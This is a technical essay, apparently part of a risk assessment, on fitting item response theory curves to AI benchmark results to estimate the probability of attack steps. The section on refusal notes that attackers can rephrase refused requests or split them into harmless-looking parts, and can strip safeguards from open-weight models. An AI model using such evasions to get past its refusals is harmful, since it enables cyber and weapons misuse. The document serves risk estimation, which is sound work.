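Jiang and colleagues found that classical estimators can become infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable estimators remain feasible but can give unreliable item parameters and rankings when the set of models is small or its abilities don't follow a bell curve. Marginal maximum likelihood and MCMC are usually considered classical, and variational inference and the neural estimator scalable. An earlier study, *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020), found that variational inference matched MCMC's accuracy while running orders of magnitude faster, but it studied human test-takers. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) continue the work on faster fitting in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, though faster fitting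 can't compensate for having too few models.

A shortage of models is the more worrying problem for a risk analyst. Cybench's matrix is small enough for any of the four tools, but its difficulty estimates are based on eight models. Unreliable item parameters may also go unnoticed, because an error in an item's slope can offset an error in its difficulty and make predictions for the models in the data look accurate. The errors may not offset each other for a new, stronger system, which is usually the one the analyst has to assess.

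### Few models, many items, clustered abilities

Human tests often have far more test-takers than items. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) points out that AI benchmarks tend to have fewer test-takers and many more items, and that the models' abilities may be skewed or fall into clusters. Having many items helps in estimating ability, because each model's θ is then estimated from hundreds or thousands of results. But each item's difficulty is estimated from only as many results as there are models.

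In the Rasch model, the standard error of an item's estimated difficulty is about 1/√(Np(1 − p)) logits when N models of known ability each try the item once and each has a probability p of passing.

| Number of models | Each has a 50% chance | Each has a 10% chance | Each has a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.96 | usually no passes at all |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

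An error of 0.58 logits turns a true success probability of 50% into a predicted 36% or 64%. To reduce the standard error to 0.2, an evaluator needs 100 models if half of them pass, about 280 if a tenth pass, and nearly 1,300 if one in fifty passes. These numbers are too low, because the formula treats the abilities as known and the models as unrelated.

Models on a leaderboard are often closely related. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) examines results from 1,000 models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and finds that the models include 869 distinct checkpoints and only 50 combinations of model family and size. Difficulty estimates fitted separately to two random cohorts of 500 models correlated at 0.992, so estimates from hundreds of models are highly repeatable. But random halves of one leaderboard contain much the same families, so any peculiarity of those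 families would affect both sets of estimates in the same way.

Sun and colleagues used only 12 models per benchmark. They refitted the difficulties with each model left out in turn, found average correlations of at least 0.97 with the original estimates, and concluded that 12 models were enough for stable estimates. This evidence is weaker than it appears because each refit uses 11 of the same 12 models, so the estimates would correlate strongly even if each were half a logit from the true difficulty.

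Slopes are harder to estimate than difficulties. If an item happens to separate the strong models from the weak ones perfectly, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated slope grows without limit. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* measured how much this inflates slopes by splitting its models into two halves, picking the 25 items with the steepest slopes in one half, and re-estimating those slopes in the other. The items kept 28% of their slope on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, a similar set. Adding prior assumptions that discourage extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. If an item's fitted slope is 2 but its true slope is 28% of that, a system whose ability is one logit below the item's difficulty has a 36% chance of success rather than the predicted 12%.

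When the tested models' abilities cluster, they leave gaps in the ability scale. Suppose the weak models all have an ability of −2, the strong ones all have +2, and all the weak models fail an item that all the strong ones pass. A curve with a slope of 5 fits these results almost perfectly, and equally well, whether its difficulty is −1 or +1. For a new system with an ability of 0, the two curves predict success rates of 99% and 1%, respectively.

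Assuming a bell curve of abilities is misleading here because it makes values near 0 the most common, and no model has an ability near 0. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* therefore drops the assumption and estimates each model's ability as a separate number. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* avoids that approach because item estimates can then stay biased even as more models are added. The bias comes from estimating each ability from too few items, so it should be a smaller concern for a benchmark with thousands of questions.

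### Items that nearly every model fails

Suppose twelve models with an ability of 0 all fail an item. The chance of this is 80% if the item's difficulty is 4 and 97% if it is 6, so the results barely distinguish between the two values. But a future system with an ability of 4 would have a 50% chance of success at the lower difficulty and a 12% chance at the higher one.

The prior that settles an item's difficulty estimate can also bias it. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* uses a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 as its prior for difficulty. With a thousand models, the data outweigh this prior for most items, but with twelve, the prior would pull the estimate for a very hard item towards the average and make the item look easier than it is.

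The error can also go the other way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fits a curve of the IRT kind to whole benchmarks rather than single items. In Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. Ho and colleagues fitted this by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

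Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models had done well on these, so most scores were on the "flat part of the sigmoid", where a large change in difficulty hardly changes the predicted score. Suppose a group of equally capable models score about 5%. A slope of 1 with a difficulty 3 units above the models' capability fits this, and so does a slope of 3 with a difficulty 1 unit above it. A model one unit more capable would score 12% on the first curve and 50% on the second. In a risk estimate, overestimating difficulty is more dangerous than underestimating it, because later models will succeed sooner than the analyst expects.

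The published error bars don't fully solve this. Ho and colleagues set them by moving one estimate until the fitting error rose by 5%, so they show how sensitive the fit is to that estimate but aren't 95% intervals. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* addresses the same concern about item-level fits, that a single best estimate doesn't show how unreliable it is when few models passed or few failed. It adds a probability distribution around the neural estimator's output. An analyst could use this distribution in a fault tree to get a range of probabilities instead of one.

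The Epoch Capabilities Index applies Ho and colleagues' method to continuously updated data and reports the results on a different scale. Predicting a model's performance from its index value also requires a benchmark's difficulty and slope. The prediction is the model's average score on that benchmark, not its chance of completing any particular task.

### Using answer probabilities

When few models are available, evaluators can try to learn more from each one by using the probabilities it assigns to the options in a multiple-choice question. If one model gives the right option 90% and another gives it 55%, an ordinary test records a pass for both. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, instead count the 90% as nine-tenths of a success. Their two-parameter model accepts these fractions alongside ordinary passes and fails,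 so it can include language models whose providers don't release the probabilities.

In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in item parameters fell in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many models. Starting from 100 models with pass-or-fail results, adding 50 models with probabilities gave slightly more precise item parameters than adding another 100 with pass-or-fail results. But adding a few models with pass-or-fail results to 100 with probabilities increased the errors, because the method gives a noisy observation the same weight as a precise one.

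These results assume that both formats have the same expected value for a given model and item, which isn't always true of real data. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two leaderboards, one with probabilities and one with passes and fails, and compared the 22 models that appeared on both. The pass-or-fail results tended to give higher ability estimates. A model that gives the right option a 60% probability on every question averages 60%, but it passes every question if the tester records only its top choice. Converting the probabilities into top choices brought the two leaderboards much closer together.

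The method also can't give a reliable difficulty estimate for an uninformative item. In high school mathematics, 121 of the 270 questions had a fitted slope of zero, so the chance of success didn't rise with ability. When the slope is close to zero, the difficulty is a ratio with a tiny denominator, so it can take almost any value.

Hacking tasks present a more basic obstacle, because an agent that takes hundreds of actions to break into a server has no single answer whose probability an evaluator could read off. Even on questions with fixed options, some models reason at length before answering, so the probability isn't directly available. The nearest substitute is the success rate over repeated runs. As Takayama and Shimizu note, repeated runs of one model reduce noise but don't add independent models. If an item is unusually easy for a model given its ability, running the model a hundred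 times only measures that deviation more precisely.

### Two abilities in one task

All of these fits give each model a single ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested this assumption on 1,040 planning problems of eight kinds. They used open models from three families, with at most 27 billion parameters, so these are far from the strongest systems. Each model answered directly, with step-by-step reasoning, or as an agent that kept notes in files.

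Huang and colleagues compared two ways of combining abilities. In a compensatory model, the abilities add up before going into the curve, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. In a noncompensatory model, each ability has its own curve and the probabilities multiply:

P(success) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Suppose a system is 2 logits above the item's difficulty on one ability and 2 logits below on the other. In a compensatory model with a matching difficulty, the strength and the weakness cancel, which gives a 50% chance of success. The noncompensatory model multiplies the two probabilities and gives 88% × 12% = 10.5%. This is the same formula as for an AND gate with two independent inputs, except that both inputs are inside one task.

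Huang and colleagues compared models with one to four abilities. The noncompensatory model with two abilities scored best on the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC). The noncompensatory model with four abilities did slightly better in cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts responses left out of the fit. Huang and colleagues still preferred the simpler two-ability model because adding the second ability gave 85% of the improvement from one ability to four. The first ability covers reasoning about single actions and their immediate results, and the second covers working out which states are reachable and which conditions every successful plan must meet at some point. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning improved the first ability but barely changed the second.

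The BIC result is less convincing than it looks because it depends on a very small sample size. The AIC and the BIC both combine a measure of fit with a penalty for each parameter, but the BIC's penalty grows with the sample size. The published values imply that Huang and colleagues used a sample size of nine, although the data contain more than ten thousand responses. With a sample size of ten or more, the model with a single ability would have the better BIC. Cross-validation gives better support for using more than one ability. Adding a second ability doubled the number of parameters and modestly improved the predictions: accuracy rose from 84.7% to 86.1%, and the typical probability given to the actual outcome (the geometric mean) rose from 70% to 72%.

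But the error about one step can be large even when the average gain is small. If the system in the example gained another 2 logits on its stronger ability and nothing on its weaker one, its chance of success would rise only from 10.5% to 11.7%, and further gains on the stronger ability could never take it above 12%. A forecaster who fitted a single ability to tasks that mostly draw on the stronger one would expect a much larger rise.

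### Refusal as a separate trait

An attacker also needs the model to cooperate. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, looks for hidden abilities in the results of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks with over 34,000 questions. Six benchmarks test general reasoning and ten test safety. Without using these labels, the method recovered two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. Ai2 found the same two when it repeated the analysis from scratch.

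MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had a correlation of 0.97 with general reasoning and no significant correlation with safety. HarmBench's correlation with safety was about 0.9 in absolute value, and its correlation with reasoning was only 0.32. The result most relevant to risk analysis is for WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ai2's version gives higher scores to models that fail to provide this knowledge. Its scores had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning and no significant correlation with safety. Models that reasoned better therefore tended to supply more dangerous knowledge, and their scores on the safety dimension were little help in predicting how much they supplied.

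Ai2 cautions that all the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. A collection of reasoning tests and safety tests is especially likely to produce a reasoning dimension and a safety dimension.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by two independent researchers and two from the UK AI Security Institute, found that safety itself has distinct components. The researchers applied factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many correlated scores, to the scores of 134 of the paper's 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers chose three factors and called them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

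Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (correlation 0.01) and moderately related to contextual harm (0.65). Models that refused more of the harmful requests in HarmBench also tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. A single "safety ability" would therefore combine traits that are unrelated or even opposed.

For a basic event, it therefore makes sense to separate willingness from skill:

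P(step succeeds) = P(model complies) × P(step succeeds | model complies).

Suppose a model complies with 10% of requests for some exploit and succeeds in 80% of those cases. Its overall success rate is then 8%, and an analyst who counts refusals as failures would place the model 3.8 logits below its real skill on this step. If the attacker then finds a wording that raises compliance to 90%, the success rate rises to 72% without any change in skill. A CWE-bench-style fit can't predict this increase because it counts blocked requests as failures.

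The refusal factor doesn't supply the compliance probability either. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* collected one response per item, with settings that minimise randomness. An attacker can rephrase a refused request or divide it into parts that look harmless, and a model that refuses the original may comply with every part. An analyst needs compliance rates for the methods the attacker would use. If the attacker has removed the safeguards from an open-weight model, the rate may be close to 100%.

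### The case for a single axis

Still, a single ability predicts scores surprisingly well. Ho and colleagues assumed one ability for simplicity, knowing that this couldn't be literally true. On average, their fit explains 71% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Their capability estimates also have an R² of 0.85 with the logarithm of the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, take a middle position, citing earlier findings that a small set of abilities often suffices.

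Ho and colleagues also describe an analysis by Greg Burnham of essentially the same data, in which two components explain most of the variation. The first is close to their capability score. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", a pattern, common in Anthropic's Claude models, of being strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. The same pattern appears in the errors of the single-axis fit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

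An R² of 0.81 means the typical error is 44% of the standard deviation in scores, or about 9 percentage points on a benchmark where the standard deviation is 20. That is accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, and the 179 models in the fit include plenty of both. But a risk analyst more often compares recent models of similar strength. If the standard deviation among those is only 10 points and the typical error stays at 9, R² falls to about 0.2. The general axis then explains little of the difference between them, and specialisation matters more.

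The figures supporting a single axis also come mostly from capability tests, where refusal rarely affects the results. They reasonably support using one ability to describe how capability grows across model generations, but give little reason to ignore refusal or special skills in a particular attack step.

Small benchmarks have too few results to estimate additional abilities well. A Rasch model for Cybench's 8 by 40 matrix has 48 abilities and difficulties to estimate from 320 results. The noncompensatory model with two abilities has 96, or about three results for each. Refusal can be handled without an extra hidden ability, because evaluators can often see it in the transcript. They can record it as a separate outcome, fit skill only to the attempts in which the AI model cooperated, and estimate compliance from the share of attempts without a refusal. This leaves some bias if AI models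 refuse harder or more harmful tasks more often.

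## Tests on held-out responses and held-out tasks

Outside simulations, researchers can test a fit by hiding some of the results, fitting the curves to the rest, and comparing the predictions with the hidden results. How hard the test is depends on what they hide. If they hide one model's result on one task, they can still estimate the model's ability from its other results and the task's difficulty from other models' results. If they hide every result for a model or a task, they need another way to estimate its ability or difficulty. An attack step that nobody has run is a task with no results, so accurate predictions of single hidden results are only weak evidence that the curves would work for it.

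### Calibration on results the fit has used

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, report low calibration errors for recent models. They fitted a two-parameter model to answers from 18 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on questions about coding, mathematics and miscellaneous knowledge. The fit combines right-or-wrong answers with open-ended responses scored by a separate model trained on human preferences. On the right-or-wrong questions, the expected calibration error was 0.04 to 0.07, and the predictions, rounded to pass or fail, matched 88% to 92% of the results.

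These figures seem to measure how well the curves fit their own data. Li and colleagues describe them as a reconstruction of the results, and use the term "held-out" only for other comparisons, such as which of two open-ended responses is better. Good calibration on the fitted data is partly automatic. In the Rasch model, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the difficulty of item j is

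∂ ln L / ∂bⱼ = Σᵢ (pᵢⱼ − yᵢⱼ),

where i runs over the models, p is the predicted probability, and y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. At the best fit this derivative is zero, so the predicted number of passes on each item equals the observed number. If 6 of 18 models solved a question, the average prediction for that question is 33%, however badly the curve would predict a nineteenth model. The same is true of items in the two-parameter model. Li and colleagues also penalise large parameter values, which loosens the match without removing it.

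Li and colleagues' experiment on contaminated data shows how a fit adapts to the results it is given. They changed some failures by weak models on hard questions into successes, as might happen if a model had seen the answers in training. They then searched for the altered results by computing (y − p)/√(p(1 − p)) for each result, which is large when a model succeeds despite a low predicted probability p. With curves fitted to the original data, this score separated altered from genuine results almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.995. It worked less well with curves fitted to the altered data, because the false successes had shifted the estimated abilities and difficulties used to compute p.

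### Hidden results for known models and items

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) report a stricter test in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*. They ran nine open-weight models (4 to 72 billion parameters) 40 times on every item, so they could compare each predicted probability with an observed success rate. Their items test four behaviours and combine a basic request with up to three additions that make it harder, such as a role-play frame or a length limit. They kept the items on which at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of its attempts, hid a random tenth of the model-item pairs, and fitted several IRT models to the rest.

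| Behaviour | Typical error, Rasch | Loss, Rasch | Loss, two-parameter | Loss, three-parameter | Loss, two abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 25 points | 7,231 | 7,284 | 6,843 | 13,779 |
| Answering harmless requests that look harmful | 22 points | 6,191 | 6,913 | 6,684 | 10,990 |
| Following instructions with constraints | 26 points | 3,537 | 3,979 | 3,644 | 5,331 |
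| Resisting pressure from the user | 23 points | 7,136 | 7,819 | 7,547 | 10,034 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square gap between predicted and observed success rates, in percentage points. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the hidden results, so lower is better. Little of the typical error is sampling noise, because the standard error of a rate measured over 40 attempts is at most 7.9 points. Removing that much noise still leaves typical errors of about 21 to 25 points. If the Rasch model predicts 50% for one of these pairs, the true rate could easily be 30% or 70%.

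Predictions with errors of this size can still be well calibrated, because the errors may cancel out over many items. The errors matter most when an attacker can retry. If they came entirely from differences in true success rate among items with the same predicted probability, the variance of those rates at a predicted 30% would be about a quarter of its maximum. If the rates also followed a beta distribution, the chance of at least one success in five tries would be about 67%, compared with 83% if every item had a 30% rate. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the items test refusal and instruction-following rather than hacking.

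The Rasch model had the lowest loss for three of the four behaviours, although the Bayesian information criterion, computed on the visible results, always favoured a model with two or three abilities. This is to be expected, because a two-ability model estimates three parameters for each item from the success rates of at most nine models, and some of those parameters end up describing accidents of the visible data. The study of planning problems described earlier found that a second ability did improve cross-validated predictions, but this doesn't contradict the result here, because that study multiplied the two abilities' probabilities instead of adding the abilities together.

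Adding a second ability nearly doubled the loss on harmful requests, but raised the typical error only from 25 to 29 points, because the loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. If a model passes 20 of 40 attempts, a prediction of 50% adds 28 to the loss and a prediction of 1% adds 92. A mistake like the 1% prediction is dangerous in a fault tree because an analyst who sees it may stop worrying about that branch.

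Even the Rasch model's refusal predictions probably included some that were confident and wrong. A tenth of the 293 × 9 pairs is about 264 pairs, or 10,500 attempts, so the model's loss was about 0.69 per attempt, the same as always predicting 50%. But when Wang and colleagues hid a random fifth of the pairs in another split, the Rasch model closed 40% of the gap between always predicting 50% and knowing every pair's observed rate. A few very confident misses in the first split could explain the difference between these results. They could also explain why the three-parameter model had a lower loss in that split without a smaller typical error, since its floor keeps predictions away from zero.

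Attackers also choose their requests, which makes average accuracy on random items less reassuring. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that searches for items a given model passes about half the time. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it found harmful requests that the model refused in roughly half of its attempts. The Rasch model predicted an average refusal rate of 83% for these requests, even though the fit included the language model's responses to them. An analyst using that prediction would have put the chance of compliance at 17% instead of about 50%. This was the worst case, and for seven of the other eight models the average prediction was between 47% and 63%.

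### Hiding progressively more of the data

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents in four settings, each hiding different information. It used public results from four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified; SWE-bench Pro, which is similar but harder; Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work at the command line; and GSO, where agents must make programs run faster. The table gives the AUC for each setting.

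| What is hidden | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single results | 0.939 | 0.870 | 0.810 | 0.925 |
| All results of an agent | 0.930 | – | – | 0.923 |
| All results on a task | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| A whole benchmark | – | 0.696 | 0.743 | – |
| Nothing (the "oracle") | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

Ge and colleagues call the last row an upper bound for IRT methods. They fitted this oracle to all the results, including those that the other methods had to predict, so its AUC partly reflects how well it fits results it has already seen. Hiding single results lowers the AUC most on GSO, from 0.916 to 0.810, even though the agent and the task both appear elsewhere in the data. A method that predicts new GSO tasks with an AUC of 0.787 therefore does almost as well as one that has other agents' results on those tasks. On SWE-bench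 Verified, hiding single results barely lowers the AUC, while hiding whole tasks lowers it by about 0.1.

### New agents made from known parts

To predict an agent with no results, Ge and colleagues split its ability into one part for the language model, θₘ, and one for the scaffold, θₛ:

P(success) = σ(θₘ + θₛ − b).

The fit can predict how model A will perform in scaffold Y if model A has run in scaffold X, model B has run in scaffold Y, and enough other combinations link them. The AUC is 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, close to the oracle's. But a baseline that ignores the agent and predicts each task's average success rate among the other agents reaches 0.852 and 0.839, so about four-fifths of the improvement over chance comes from knowing which tasks are hard.

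Ge and colleagues stress that the method can't handle a new language model or scaffold. It therefore usually can't help a risk analyst assess a model released last month. Even for combinations of known models and scaffolds, the predicted ability was off by 0.79 logits on average in a test on 30 agents. In the three-step chain from earlier, an error of that size would raise the top tier's probability from 28.5% to 53% or lower it to 10%, and would raise the lower tier's from 2.7% to 11% or lower it to 0.4%.

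If an analyst can run the new agent on a benchmark, a short test gives a better estimate than a prediction from the agent's model and scaffold. Ge and colleagues found that about 10 randomly chosen tasks reduced the error to the same 0.79 without any information about the model or scaffold. They also tried adaptive testing, which picks the task with the largest p(1 − p) under the current estimate, because tasks with a success probability near 50% are the most informative. Starting from the predicted ability helped at first, but made little difference after roughly 40 tasks.

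The additive formula has weaker support than the high AUC suggests. On SWE-bench Verified, adding the two abilities gave an AUC of 0.939, while using only the larger or only the smaller gave 0.937. These formulas predict very different gains for an attacker who gets a better scaffold. Suppose the model's ability is 2 and the scaffold's rises from 0 to 1. The sum rises by one logit, which would turn a 50% chance of success into 73%, but the larger of the two stays at 2. The scaffold estimates are also often unreliable, since 46 of the 72 scaffolds in the combined data appear only once. In those cases, the fit can't separate the effect of a good scaffold from that of a model that did unusually well.

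A new agent may also be stronger than every agent in the fit. Wang and colleagues tested five models from families absent from their original nine, keeping the item difficulties fixed. When a model's ability was within the range of the original nine, a short adaptive test came within 0.13 to 0.24 logits, on average, of the estimate from all the items. Outside that range, the average gap was as large as 0.74 logits. The most extreme case was Falcon-H1R-7B on refusing harmful requests, where its estimated ability was 4.91 from the short test and 3.60 from the full set of items. After they added new items chosen to suit the model, the estimate fell to 3.28. For an item of difficulty 3.6, these three abilities imply refusal rates of 79%, 50% and 42%.

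### Tasks that no agent has tried

In plain IRT, the difficulty of a task with no responses in the training data does not appear in the likelihood, so its estimate comes only from the prior, which is the same for every such task. The model therefore predicts the same success probability for a given agent on all these tasks, and the AUC among that agent's attempts at them is exactly 0.5.

Ge and colleagues instead predict the difficulty from a description of the task. They first fit an ordinary Rasch model to the tasks that have results. They then turn each task j into a list of numbers fⱼ, called features, and use ridge regression to find the weights w and the constant c that minimise

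Σⱼ (bⱼ − w·fⱼ − c)² + λ‖w‖².

The first term makes the predicted difficulties match the fitted ones. The second penalizes large weights, which would otherwise fit chance patterns when there are many features and few tasks. For a new task with features f, the predicted difficulty is b̂ = w·f + c, and the predicted chance of success is σ(θ − b̂).

The features are an embedding and a set of 15 ratings, mostly on scales of 1 to 5. The embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes internally from the task and its reference solution. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 12 properties, such as how much specialised knowledge the task needs and how hard it is to verify a solution. A GPT-5.4 agent explored the code repository and rated the other three. With both kinds of features, the AUC on new tasks was between 0.763 and 0.841, compared with 0.656 to 0.732 for a baseline that uses each agent's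 average success rate on the other tasks as its prediction.

This baseline does better than 0.5, even though it uses no information about the new tasks, because the AUC compares attempts by different agents. Suppose one agent solves 80% of tasks and another solves 20%, and both attempt the same tasks. If we pick a success and a failure at random, the success comes from the strong agent and the failure from the weak one 64% of the time. Both come from the same agent another 32% of the time, which is a tie and counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

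Risk analysts usually want to know how hard a particular step is for a particular agent. The pooled AUC measures how well a model predicts this together with how well it predicts which agents are strong, which is easier. If the AUC were computed separately for each agent and then averaged, the baseline would score 0.5, and any excess over that would come from the task features.

The predictions also rely on properties of the reference solution and of the tests that check an agent's work, and this information would often be missing for an attack step. When Ge and colleagues used ratings based only on the problem statement, the AUC was 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.718 on SWE-bench Pro, 0.710 on GSO and 0.789 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The GSO figure is no better than the baseline's 0.718. Adding the state of the repository helped only a little, but on GSO adding the solution alone raised the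 AUC from 0.728 to 0.774. An analyst modelling an attack on an undiscovered flaw can describe the step, and perhaps the target system, but has no working exploit to show the rater.

Some choices may have made the results slightly better than they would be on fresh data. Ge and colleagues picked the best of 17 embedding models by its AUC on held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks. They also selected the 15 ratings by hand after seeing which were useful, though on a different random split. The results can also depend on which model does the rating. With embeddings and ratings combined, the AUC on GSO in one comparison was 0.804 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the rater and 0.701 with GPT-5.4. On the other three benchmarks, the AUCs for different raters were within about 0.02 of each other.

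### A whole benchmark hidden

In the hardest setting, Ge and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and predicted results on the fourth. This requires splitting ability into model and scaffold, because few complete agents appear on more than one leaderboard. With the ratings alone, the AUC was 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, compared with baselines of 0.571 and 0.637. Adding the embeddings lowered the AUC to 0.674 and 0.719. They describe the predicted difficulties as a coarse first estimate for benchmark designers, to be refined once some agents have attempted the tasks.

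This setting is the closest to a basic event, since an attack step is likely to be a different kind of task from those in the benchmarks. But the AUC doesn't measure how hard a new kind of task is overall, which is what an analyst most needs to know about it. Ge and colleagues' joint fit of all four benchmarks puts the average difficulty at −0.87 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.41 for SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 for GSO, leaving out tasks that no agent solved. If a regression trained on the other benchmarks had placed every GSO task two logits too low, the order of the predictions and the AUC would be the same, but the predicted chance that an agent with an ability of 1.9 solves an average GSO task would be 73% instead of 27%.

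### From a ranking to a probability

The next table shows the effect of four changes to the three-step chain, none of which would affect the AUC. In each case the analyst changes θ − b for every step, then converts the results into probabilities and multiplies them.

| Change to every θ − b | Chain, top tier | Chain, lower tier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 2.7% |
| Add one logit | 59% | 15% |
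| Subtract one logit | 7% | 0.3% |
| Double it | 45% | 0.4% |
| Halve it | 20% | 6% |

AUC alone can't show which row is right. Ge and colleagues report no calibration measure for any setting, even in the appendices. They were building a tool for benchmark designers and agent developers, for whom a ranking is often enough. Since the method outputs probabilities, anyone could compute a Brier score or calibration error from the same experiments without running new agents, and Ge and colleagues have published their code.

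The probabilities for new tasks are also likely to be too extreme, because the formula σ(θ − b̂) treats the predicted difficulty as exact. Suppose an agent's ability is 3 logits below a task's predicted difficulty, so the formula gives 4.7%. If the true difficulties of such tasks follow a bell curve centered on the prediction, the tasks that are easier than predicted raise the average success rate more than the harder ones lower it, because the rate can't fall below zero.

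| Standard deviation of the difficulty error | Average true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 logits | 4.7% |
| 1 logit | 6.9% |
| 1.5 logits | 9.7% |
| 2 logits | 13% |

An analyst who uses 4.7% would therefore understate the average success probability by a factor of two if the errors in predicted difficulty have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, even though the predictions are right on average. For a chain of three such steps with independent errors, the true average would be about eight times the analyst's figure. At high probabilities, the formula overstates success instead. Analysts can correct this bias by averaging the curve over the likely error in b̂, and they can estimate the size of that error by cross-validation. But the errors on attack steps could be larger than those on held-out software tasks, and cross-validation on the software tasks would not reveal that.

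### Calibration at low probabilities

Average calibration errors are hard to interpret when successes are rare. An error of 5 percentage points is minor if the true probability is 50%, but if the true probability is 5%, the same error could make the estimate twice the true value or zero. In a three-step chain, entering 55% instead of 50% for each step raises the overall probability by a third, while entering 10% instead of 5% makes it eight times as large.

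The expected calibration error can also hide large errors in predictions of rare successes, because it weights each group of predictions by its size. Suppose 4% of the predictions are near 5%, those attempts succeed 15% of the time, and every other prediction is perfect. The calibration error is then 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004. Li and colleagues report an overall error of 0.04 to 0.07, which is at least ten times as large, so their low predictions could be wrong by a factor of three. A more useful report would give the predicted and observed rates separately for predictions below, say, 10%, along with the number of tasks in that group.

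Wang and colleagues made 40 attempts per item, which is unusually many but still too few to check a small probability for a single item. If the true success rate is 5%, all 40 attempts will fail 13% of the time. After 40 failures, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is 7.2%, so the data can't distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from one of 5%. Their selection rule also removes the items on which every model nearly always failed or nearly always passed, so the held-out errors come from items where at least one model had a middling success rate.

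Pooling attempts across tasks makes low probabilities easier to check. To estimate a success rate near 5% with a standard error of one percentage point, an evaluator needs about 475 independent attempts, spread over many tasks. None of the three studies makes this check for low predictions on new tasks, and none uses offensive hacking tasks. Wang and colleagues' set of harmful requests comes closest, but it measures whether a model refuses, not whether it could carry out the attack.

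An evaluator who can run some tasks similar to the attack step could also use them to correct the overall level of the predictions. The simplest correction is to add one constant to every θ − b̂, chosen so that the predicted number of successes matches the observed number. If about 20% of attempts succeed, the standard error of this constant is roughly 0.4 logits after 40 attempts on different tasks and 0.25 after 100. If only 2% succeed, the standard error is still about 0.7 logits after 100 attempts, and an error of that size would double or halve a small probability.

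## Success curves based on human task time

An analyst who can't run an attack step needs another way to place it on the difficulty scale. Ge and colleagues used ratings from language models, which worked best when the rater could see a solution. A simpler predictor is how long a skilled person needs to do the task. METR, a research non-profit, uses this measure to track AI progress, and several groups have applied its method to hacking. Task time appeals to risk modellers because people can often estimate it even when nobody may legally test an AI system on the step. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, may not know whether an exploit is one logit harder than a benchmark task, but will probably have a view on whether it takes twenty minutes or two days.

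### Human time in place of fitted difficulty

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on the method, set

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where t is the time a person needs for the task, and h and β are two numbers fitted to each agent. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon is a length of human work. The agent itself usually finishes much faster.

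This is the two-parameter model with two changes. The logarithm of human time replaces the fitted difficulty, so ln h replaces the ability θ, and the slope belongs to the agent instead of the task. Because the human times are known in advance, each agent's curve depends only on that agent's results.

When each agent has its own slope, an agent with a shorter horizon can be more likely to succeed on short tasks. Suppose agent A has a horizon of 4 hours and gains one logit each time the task length halves, while agent B has a horizon of 16 hours and gains half a logit. On a 15-minute task, the formula gives A a 98% chance of success and B 95%, so A would fail less than half as often as B.

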